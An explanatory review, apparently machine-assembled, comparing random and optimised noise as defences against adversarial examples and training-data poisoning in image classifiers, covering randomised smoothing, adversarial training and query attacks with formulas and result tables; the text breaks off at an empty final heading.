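# Random noise versus optimised noise as a defence against adversarial and poisoning attacks

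## What are adversarial and poisoning attacks, and how can noise defend against them?

Machine-learning classifiers learn from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions depart from the correct labels. Each adjustment follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model labels new inputs. Poisoning attacks change the training data, while adversarial attacks change the inputs to a trained model. These changes are often too small for a person to see.

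Some defences add noise, meaning small disturbances, to the data or to the model's own computations. Some defenders draw this noise at random, while others optimise it for a stated purpose, usually by gradient steps. Random noise takes almost no computation to produce, while optimised noise takes more and sometimes requires a second network, so it matters in practice whether optimising the noise improves the defence. Most of the experiments use image classifiers.

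### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and a network called GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reproduces the picture.

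The attacker computes the change from the model itself. Where training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the fast gradient sign method takes it with respect to the input, keeps only the sign for each value, and moves every value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the result back into the permitted range after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better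 than PGD. PGD has since become a standard test.

### Three kinds of poisoning

A poison is a training example that an attacker has altered so that the model trained on it misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classify poisoning attacks by their goal. Integrity attacks cause particular errors in a model that otherwise works, while availability attacks make the whole model perform badly.

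Targeted poisoning is an integrity attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen, unmodified test input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that tells dogs from fish. To make it mistake a certain fish for a dog, they slightly altered the pixels of a dog photograph so that the network's internal features for it nearly matched those of the fish. A human labeller would still correctly call the picture a dog. Training on this poisoned image moves the boundary between the classes to put the image on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are similar. One poison per trial succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker, because only the network's last layer was trained and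 it had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801). When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisons and reached success rates of up to 60%.

Behind this lies a problem on two levels. The attacker chooses changes δ to the training data so as to

minimise L(target, wrong label, θ(δ)), where θ(δ) are the weights that training on the altered data produces.

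An exact solution would require a full training run for every candidate δ, so attackers approximate it, typically using a surrogate model that they train themselves. Gradient matching is the strongest attack on models trained from scratch among those that Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) set out to stop in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. It shapes the poisons so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target.

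A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoning attack trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger pattern. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on signs without the sticker dropped by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor. *BadNets* assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process, but later attacks need much less control. Sleeper Agent, which *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used to test its defence, leaves the labels correct and hides the trigger in faint changes to a small share of the training images.

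Unlearnable examples are training data altered throughout so that models trained on them do badly on clean data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to each image to bring the model's loss on it close to zero. This leaves little for training to correct, so the network learns the link between noise and label instead of the content of the picture. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, scored 94.77% on clean CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training and 19.93% after training on the altered set. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

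Unlearnable examples are technically an availability attack, but Huang and colleagues proposed them as a way to protect personal photographs, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also surveys them as a form of protection. The "attacker" is the owner of the data and the "defender" is whoever scrapes it without permission, so a noise defence that works against unlearnable examples removes the owner's protection.

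### How large a change is allowed

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the attacker's change, which can be measured in different ways. The ℓ∞ norm measures it by the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Poisoning papers usually omit the denominator and write ε = 8 or ε = 16.

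The ℓ2 norm measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 size is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by half its range. A model that is robust under one norm may therefore not be robust under the other. Neither norm suits visible triggers well. For example, in one of their backdoor tests, Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on the training images, which replaces 16 of the 1,024 pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

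A second budget limits the share of the training set that a poisoner may alter. In the usual CIFAR-10 test it is 1%, or 500 of 50,000 images, but Huang and colleagues altered every image in their main experiments.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little beyond the ability to query it, and grey-box in between. Liu and colleagues' poisoning experiments on models trained from scratch are grey-box because the attacker knows the victim model's architecture but not the random weights it starts training from.

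### Where a defender can put noise

Liu and colleagues add noise to the training inputs and draw new noise at every pass. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input at prediction time, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. Other methods add noise inside the network. *DIGN* (2026) describes RSE, which places noise in the convolutional layers and averages the noisy predictions, and Learn2Perturb, which perturbs the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Parametric noise injection (PNI) can perturb either activations or weights. Differentially private training, which Geiping and colleagues test against poisoning, clips the gradients during training and adds noise to them.

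In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) used hardware errors as noise. They lowered a graphics processor's voltage during training until it made tiny arithmetic errors, which affected every operation, including the gradient calculations. Their three small networks retained more accuracy under PGD attacks than copies trained at normal voltage, but the gain was noticeably smaller for the deepest network. Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary.

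The protection noise offers depends on whether it is added during training or at prediction time. Noise added only during training leaves a fixed model that an attacker can probe repeatedly. Noise at prediction time makes the model's answers vary from one probe to the next, but by then any poisoned training data has already shaped the weights. It may still disrupt a backdoor's trigger.

### Random noise and optimised noise

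Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the model or the input. Liu and colleagues use three types. Bernoulli noise changes each value by exactly +μ or −μ, uniform noise changes it by any amount between the two, and Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation μ. These types differ in strength at the same μ. At μ = 16, Bernoulli noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 3.48. Gaussian noise is about as large on average, though roughly a third of its values exceed 16 in magnitude, and uniform noise has an ℓ2 size of about 2.0. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' observation that Bernoulli and Gaussian noise generally stop more poisons than uniform noise but also reduce accuracy more.

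Optimised noise is noise, or a distribution of noise, that the defender chooses by minimising or maximising a stated objective. Some methods are borderline. PNI learns the scale of its noise together with the network's weights, and coloured noise injection also learns how the noise in different places is correlated. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) computes these correlations from how altered inputs shift the activations. These methods still draw their noise at random, but the distribution depends on the model, so they belong with optimised noise.

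The objective matters more than the fact of optimising. Adversarial training looks for noise that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisers:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the budget allows. For each training example, the inner step searches S for the change that most increases the current model's loss, in practice using PGD. The outer step is ordinary training on the altered examples. As the weights change, the attack starts again against the new model. A low value of the whole expression would mean that no permitted change does much damage, though PGD only approximates the inner maximum. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Geiping and colleagues adapt the method to poisoning by generating new poisons during training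 instead of adversarial examples. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives the formula that Huang and colleagues use to make data unlearnable.

Friendly noise is made as large as possible while keeping the model's prediction almost unchanged. For the same image and budget, it differs greatly from the noise used in adversarial training, because adversarial training uses the changes to which the model is most sensitive and friendly noise has to avoid them. Meta-learning trains a noise generator so that a model has a lower loss on attacks after taking a training step on the generator's output. A defender who uses randomised smoothing can tune the noise to maximise a certified radius, the ℓ2 distance within which no change to the input can alter the smoothed prediction. This certificate is a proof that covers any attack within the radius, including new ones, whereas the other three objectives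 are supported only by experiments.

### Measuring whether a defence works

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data, and robust accuracy is accuracy on the same data under attack. The main measure for poisoning is poison success. In targeted poisoning, this is the share of trials in which the model gives the target the attacker's label. In backdoor attacks, it is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. For unlearnable examples, the measure of a defence is clean accuracy.

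All these figures depend on how hard the attacker tried. NIST notes that many past defences passed weak tests and then failed against stronger ones; one team circumvented 13 of them. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against random noise at prediction time, the attacker can average gradients over many draws until the noise cancels out, which is called expectation over transformation. Against a training defence, Geiping and colleagues found that the attacker does best by training the surrogate model with the same defence and settings. For unlearnable examples, the roles reverse and the scraper adapts. Zhang and colleagues find that owners' protections have mostly faced scrapers who adapt weakly or not at all.

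Small samples limit the poisoning results further. Each targeted trial requires a new set of poisons and a newly trained model, so Geiping and colleagues ran only 20 trials per result. Liu and colleagues also used 20 poisoned datasets to test their defence against gradient matching. With 20 trials, each one changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. The standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/20), which for 10% gives ±6.7 points, as Geiping and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues report ±2.01 for the same rate and number of trials. Their values match p(1 − p)/√20, which takes the square root of only the number of trials, so their error bars for gradient matching look too narrow.

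A defence that blocks an attack in all 20 trials may still be imperfect, because an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 about 5% of the time. A second defence would have to let through five of 20 attacks (25%) before Fisher's exact test showed a significant difference between the two at the 5% level. Backdoor studies appear to have larger samples, since Liu and colleagues tested each of 24 models on 1,000 triggered images, but images tested on the same model are not independent trials.

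Comparisons across papers are weaker still. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attack performance varied substantially with the training protocol, architecture and dataset. Gradient matching against undefended models trained from scratch succeeded in 90% of trials for Geiping and colleagues and 75% for Liu and colleagues, who used much the same set-up but trained for 80 passes over the data instead of 40. The longer training may explain the gap, but the difference is only three trials and may be due to chance.

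## Why does random noise disturb a model so much less than an attacker's noise of the same size?

A classifier combines thousands of input values into one answer. Random noise changes some values in ways that push the answer towards the wrong label and others in ways that push it away, so the effects largely cancel. An attacker picks the sign of every change so that the effects add up. The difference between the two effects grows with the number of input values.

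### A worked example

The simplest classifier gives each input a score w·x: it multiplies each of the d input values by a weight and adds up the results. The label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suppose that every value changes by exactly ε, either up or down. If coin flips decide the signs, the average shift in the score is zero and its standard deviation is

ε × √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

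An attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the shift is

ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Both changes have the same ℓ∞ size, ε, and the same ℓ2 size, ε√d, so the gap comes entirely from the signs. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have the same magnitude. If the weights are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, their average magnitude is s√(2/π). Then ‖w‖₁ is about ds√(2/π), ‖w‖₂ is about s√d, and the ratio is about √(2d/π). This is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, and about 310 for the 224 × 224 colour images that many networks use for ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

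If an attack with ε = 8/255 just reaches the threshold on a CIFAR-10 image, random noise of the same size would have to land 44 standard deviations from its average to do the same, which in practice never happens. For a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, the noise would need to be 19 times as large, or about 150 of the 255 brightness steps.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are not linear, but the linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues relies on them being almost linear near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its adversarial version were many pieces apart, and the fast gradient sign method's directions crossed more pieces than random directions did. This contradicts the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. It doesn't remove the gap between random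 noise and an attacker's noise, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes and the gap depends on how flat the boundary between two labels is.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) quantified this in *Robustness of classifiers*. Let r be the shortest distance from an image to the boundary. In d dimensions, a random direction points mostly along a flat boundary and only slightly towards it, so random noise must have a size on the order of √d × r to cross, or roughly 55r for CIFAR-10. They also showed that a small amount of optimisation makes mostly random noise much more damaging. If m directions are chosen at random and the attacker finds the best combination of them, the distance falls to about √(d/m) × r. For CIFAR-10, this is only about 10r when m is 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 directions.

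Their proof also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction, the ball's radius must be at least 5d times r, which is more than 15,000 times r for CIFAR-10. In tests on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the average distance was within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction for m from d down to d/100. The smallest m tested was still well above 1, the purely random case. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of one network looked flat enough to satisfy the condition at about m = d/1000, so the √d result for trained networks is partly an extrapolation.

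### Random noise on trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of noise in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, then searched along the gradient for the smallest change that would alter each image's label. In the median pairing, the search succeeded on 90% of correctly classified test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With perturbations up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the size and 41% at up to ten times. On two ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 49 times as many values, random perturbations up to ten times the size succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of images.

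They also proved that if the boundary is flat and random noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R, the chance that one draw crosses it is at most

½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10 and R = 10r, this is about one in ten million. Even 2,000 draws should then change the label of no more than about one image in 5,000, far below the observed 41%. The search followed only one gradient direction per image, so the boundary was probably closer than measured, which may explain part of the gap. Curvature and multiple routes to an error may also contribute. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one adversarial direction to the next, whereas a single flat boundary has only one shortest route.

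The gap also depends on typical images lying some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the two classes touch, so that in high dimensions most points lie almost on the boundary. The chance that random noise changes the label then stays roughly constant as the dimension d grows. A classifier that separates its classes with a margin is more useful, but the margin also prevents tests with random noise from revealing its weakness to an attacker's noise.

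### Does high dimension cause the weakness?

The linear example predicts that larger inputs make attacks easier. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the worst-case shift to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to √d, because networks normally start with weights of about 1/√d, which shrink as inputs are added. With weights of that size, random noise shifts the score by about ε whatever the size of the image, while the worst-case shift grows with √d. They proved this growth for most common architectures before training and found experimentally that it persisted after training, though strong penalties on the gradients weakened it and eventually removed it.

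More recent evidence supports the prediction. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, changing d while keeping the content the same. Attacks became consistently easier as resolution rose, on both standard and robustness-enhanced networks. They also found that real classes occupy regions that shrink exponentially as d grows. Proofs that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable may therefore not apply, because they assume that each class spreads smoothly through the space of possible images. The researchers leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the networks.

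*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) takes the second view. It argues that the right quantity is the "PM dimension", which tracks robustness and which training can reduce, rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. If the paper is right, a defender can narrow the gap without making the images smaller.

### What each noise does during training

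A defender can add either kind of noise to the training images. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the effect of small random noise. Let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input value. The loss on the noisy input is approximately

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + ξ·∇ₓL + ½ ξᵀHξ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term disappears on averaging because ξ averages to zero, which leaves only the much smaller last term. For the loss ½(y − t)², where y is the network's output and t the target, this last term has two parts, one of which vanishes near the minimum that training seeks. The result is

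average loss with noise ≈ ordinary loss + (σ²/2) × average of ‖∇ₓy‖₂²

Training on noise is thus roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on squared gradients, which favours functions that change slowly. The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the data. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, Bishop found a similar penalty that gives gradients more weight where the network is confident.

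With worst-case noise, the middle term doesn't cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to a first approximation, the strongest attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, ‖∇ₓL‖₁, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the gradient's ordinary length, ‖∇ₓL‖₂. Training on clean and attacked images in equal parts therefore penalises this norm with weight ε/2.

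In the linear example, if a score has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 44 and fits its target exactly, random noise of size ε = 8/255 adds about 0.0005 to the average loss ½(y − t)², while worst-case noise of the same size adds about 0.96, nearly 2,000 times as much. Random noise would have to be 44 times as large to add the same amount, or about 350 brightness steps, which is more than the full range of a pixel.

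Goodfellow and colleagues tested the difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the same type of network in four ways and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method:

| Noise added in training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Random, exactly +ε or −ε per pixel | 86.2% |
| Random, uniform between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
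| Adversarial, by the fast gradient sign method | 17.9% |

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise often has almost no effect on the loss and in many cases lowers it, so training on it gives the network few hard examples. The adversarially trained network had the advantage of facing the same one-step attack in training and in testing, and its 17.9% error rate doesn't measure its resistance to PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had also enlarged the network for adversarial training, though size alone is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 70 percentage points.

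*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds a similar divide in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Making a model robust to all but a small fraction of random perturbations reduces its ordinary performance by an amount that vanishes as the input dimension d grows. The loss does not vanish if the model must withstand the worst-case perturbation.

### Errors under noise and adversarial examples

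None of this means that random noise and adversarial examples are unrelated. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that the errors a model makes under Gaussian noise already predict how close its adversarial examples will be. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at distance

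r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, r is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this prediction for most test images, including networks trained on Gaussian noise. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

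A related result holds for the noisy copies, whatever the model. If the model misclassifies a share μ of them, where μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within a distance of −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compactly a set of given probability can be arranged. The theorem doesn't limit how far the original, noise-free image may be from an error, so the evidence for the link in clean images is experimental.

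If the link holds, making a model more accurate under noise should also make it somewhat more robust to attacks, but the formula implies that even large cuts in the error rate bring small gains. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. Increasing it to 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget, would require an error rate of about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues' networks made far more errors than that. One that they trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They found that training on Gaussian noise improved adversarial robustness moderately and that adversarial training improved it more. Randomised smoothing uses the same relation between noise and distance to build its certificates.

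Sutton and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, even strong training noise barely reduced the share of images open to attack, and it caused a large drop in accuracy. The two findings are compatible because they counted an image as open to attack if any change up to an ℓ2 size of 5, ten times the common budget, succeeded. An image whose nearest error moved from a distance of 0.2 to 0.4 would count as open to attack both before and after.

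Evidence from inside the network also supports the link. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* added noise to a network's activations and shaped it using the network's responses to either attacked images or images with Gaussian noise. The two versions gave similar robustness, though the Gaussian one did slightly worse against weaker white-box attacks. Several other image changes also gave some protection, but less than Gaussian noise. This suggests that Gaussian noise disturbs many of the same internal features as an attack does, only more weakly.

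A model can still become robust to small attacks without handling noise better. Ford and colleagues examined the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which appears to resist small changes by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. Training with noise can also make a model less accurate on images altered in other ways. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, training with noise of σ = 0.1 cut accuracy from 85.7% to 19.4%.

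## Does noise added at prediction time stop adversarial examples, and does learning it help?

Random noise at prediction time can provably stop small attacks if the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A single noisy prediction takes far less computation but has no such guarantee, and an attacker who knows about the noise can average much of it away. Some defenders therefore learn the scale or shape of the noise, or train the network to work accurately under it. The largest reported gains come from a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, though the attacks used to measure those gains may have been too weak.

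### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise ξ of standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ξ) = c)

Let p be the probability of the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to x with an ℓ2 size below R can alter g's answer, where

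R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with p = 1 − μ, as an approximation for ordinary networks. For the smoothed classifier, it is a guarantee for every base classifier.

The proof looks for the worst case. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Many base classifiers would give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes after the shift is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and its share falls to

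Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The winning label's guaranteed share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. An attack of size 0.5 then leaves the winning label with at least 91% of the votes, but an attack of size 1.74 could leave it with only 12%. Because the classifier could be the linear one, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which is too large for the guarantee in this example. The guarantee covers changes of up to about 5 brightness steps per value, and covering all 8 would require p above 0.9997.

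Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

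The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). This gives a maximum radius of about 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, so a thousand times as much computation multiplies the maximum by only about 2.5. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

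The noise also has to be much larger than the attacks it stops. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is a distance of about 28 from the original, 24 times the radius in the example. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on Gaussian noise of the same σ. Even so, the classifier became less accurate as the noise increased, falling on ImageNet from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

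### How much smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, using the best σ for each radius.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report higher figures for a method called HyCAS. It combines Gaussian input noise with random filters and masks inside the network, and it limits how much each block of layers can magnify a change. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with the better of σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 at each radius:

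| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 75.3% | 43.4% | 23.2% | 9.3% | 0% |
| HyCAS | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.8% | 23.4% | 12.5% |

On ImageNet they report 55.6% for HyCAS at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1.

This improvement may be overstated. Dhar and colleagues list plain smoothing on ImageNet at 0% for radius 1, where Cohen and colleagues measured 37%. Dhar's values for plain smoothing match Cohen's 2019 values at twice the radius, so the columns in Dhar's table are probably shifted. Compared with Cohen's figures, HyCAS gains about 7 points at radius 0.5 and 4 points at radius 1.

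The HyCAS certificate is also questionable because it assumes that the whole network magnifies a change by at most a factor of 2. The argument establishes this limit only for each block, and the factors multiply across successive blocks, so ten blocks could magnify a change by up to 1,024. Unless some further constraint limits the product, the certified radii are too large. The comparison also omits denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy with a separate network before classifying it, so it doesn't establish the best current result.

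Even if its reported results are correct, HyCAS certifies fewer than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at the radius of 1.74 needed to cover every 8/255 change. Adversarially trained networks have far higher accuracy against changes of that size, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed against attacks researchers haven't tried.

### Why a single noisy prediction is weaker

To avoid the extra computation of voting, many defenders classify each input once, with a new draw of noise. The attacker can't predict the draw, but can look for one altered image that fools the classifier on most draws. To find it, the attacker uses expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues proposed in 2018. This method averages the gradient over K draws before each step.

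The average gradient over K noise draws approaches the gradient of the expected loss as K grows. *DIGN* gives its expected squared error as V/K, where V measures how much the gradient varies between draws. If the gradients are similar, a few draws are enough for a good estimate. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian input noise of σ = 0.1, gradients from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If they have similar lengths, ten draws reduce the expected squared error to about 13% of the squared length of the true average gradient, so the attacker can estimate that gradient fairly well despite the noise.

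In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network, EfficientNet-B0, with Gaussian noise and kept the noise on at prediction time. Under a standard ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.03, about 8/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% without noise to 25.5% with it. Accuracy with noise was only 12.0% when the attacker averaged gradients to account for the randomness, so about half of the apparent gain depended on the attack ignoring it.

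Noise can reduce robustness if the network wasn't trained with it. *DIGN* tested a network that had undergone adversarial training without noise. Adding noise at prediction time lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 47.0% to 39.0%. The attack on the noisy version averaged over 20 draws of the noise.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise is more useful against an attacker who can't compute gradients. Many deployed models return only scores for each input. A query attack estimates the gradient by comparing scores at nearby points. Let f be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The attacker picks a random direction u and a small step μ, and calculates

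[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ × u

Averaging this over many directions approximates the gradient. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add new Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to every query. The attacker instead compares f(x + μu + νv₁) with f(x + νv₂), where v₁ and v₂ are independent draws.

If f is roughly linear near x with gradient g, the difference the attacker wants to measure has a typical size of μ‖g‖. The defender's noise adds an error of about √2 × ν‖g‖, which is √2 × ν/μ times as large. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, that is a factor of 28, and averaging ten answers per point only reduces it to 9. Qin and colleagues' theorem also depends on the ratio ν/μ, but it gives an upper bound on the queries an attacker needs, so it doesn't prove that the attacker needs that many.

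The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. When μ = ν, the error is only 1.4 times the signal, and in Qin and colleagues' tests with both at 0.01, an attack called NES succeeded on almost all images. The attacker can't increase μ indefinitely, because larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. Still, the option of taking larger steps weakens the earlier evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, where Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that small noise neutralised most of eight query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that this result overestimates the defence because it ignores attackers who choose a larger step.

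In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues let each attacker tune the step size and average up to ten answers. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. For CIFAR-10, the table gives clean accuracy and the share of images on which each of three attacks failed. NES and Bandit estimate gradients, while Square tries random square patches and keeps those that help.

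| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES fails | Bandit fails | Square fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 48% | 12% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noise | 92.4% | 52% | 84% | 38% |
| RSE (fixed noise in the layers) | 84.1% | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| PNI (learned noise scales) | 87.2% | 73% | 82% | 61% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 62% | 50% |
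| Adversarial training and input noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 84% | 89% | 73% |

Small noise on an ordinary network did little against NES or Square once the attackers adapted. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images made a large difference and let the defender use more noise with little further loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the adversarially trained network raised Square's failure rate by 23 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

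Averaging uses more queries per step, which matters when the attacker has a limited number. In a separate test on ImageNet with ν = 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised the failure rate of NES from 76% to 78%, because the attack could take fewer steps. The failure rate of Square fell from 35% to 17%, so the protection noise gives depends on the attack even when queries are limited.

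### Optimising the answers

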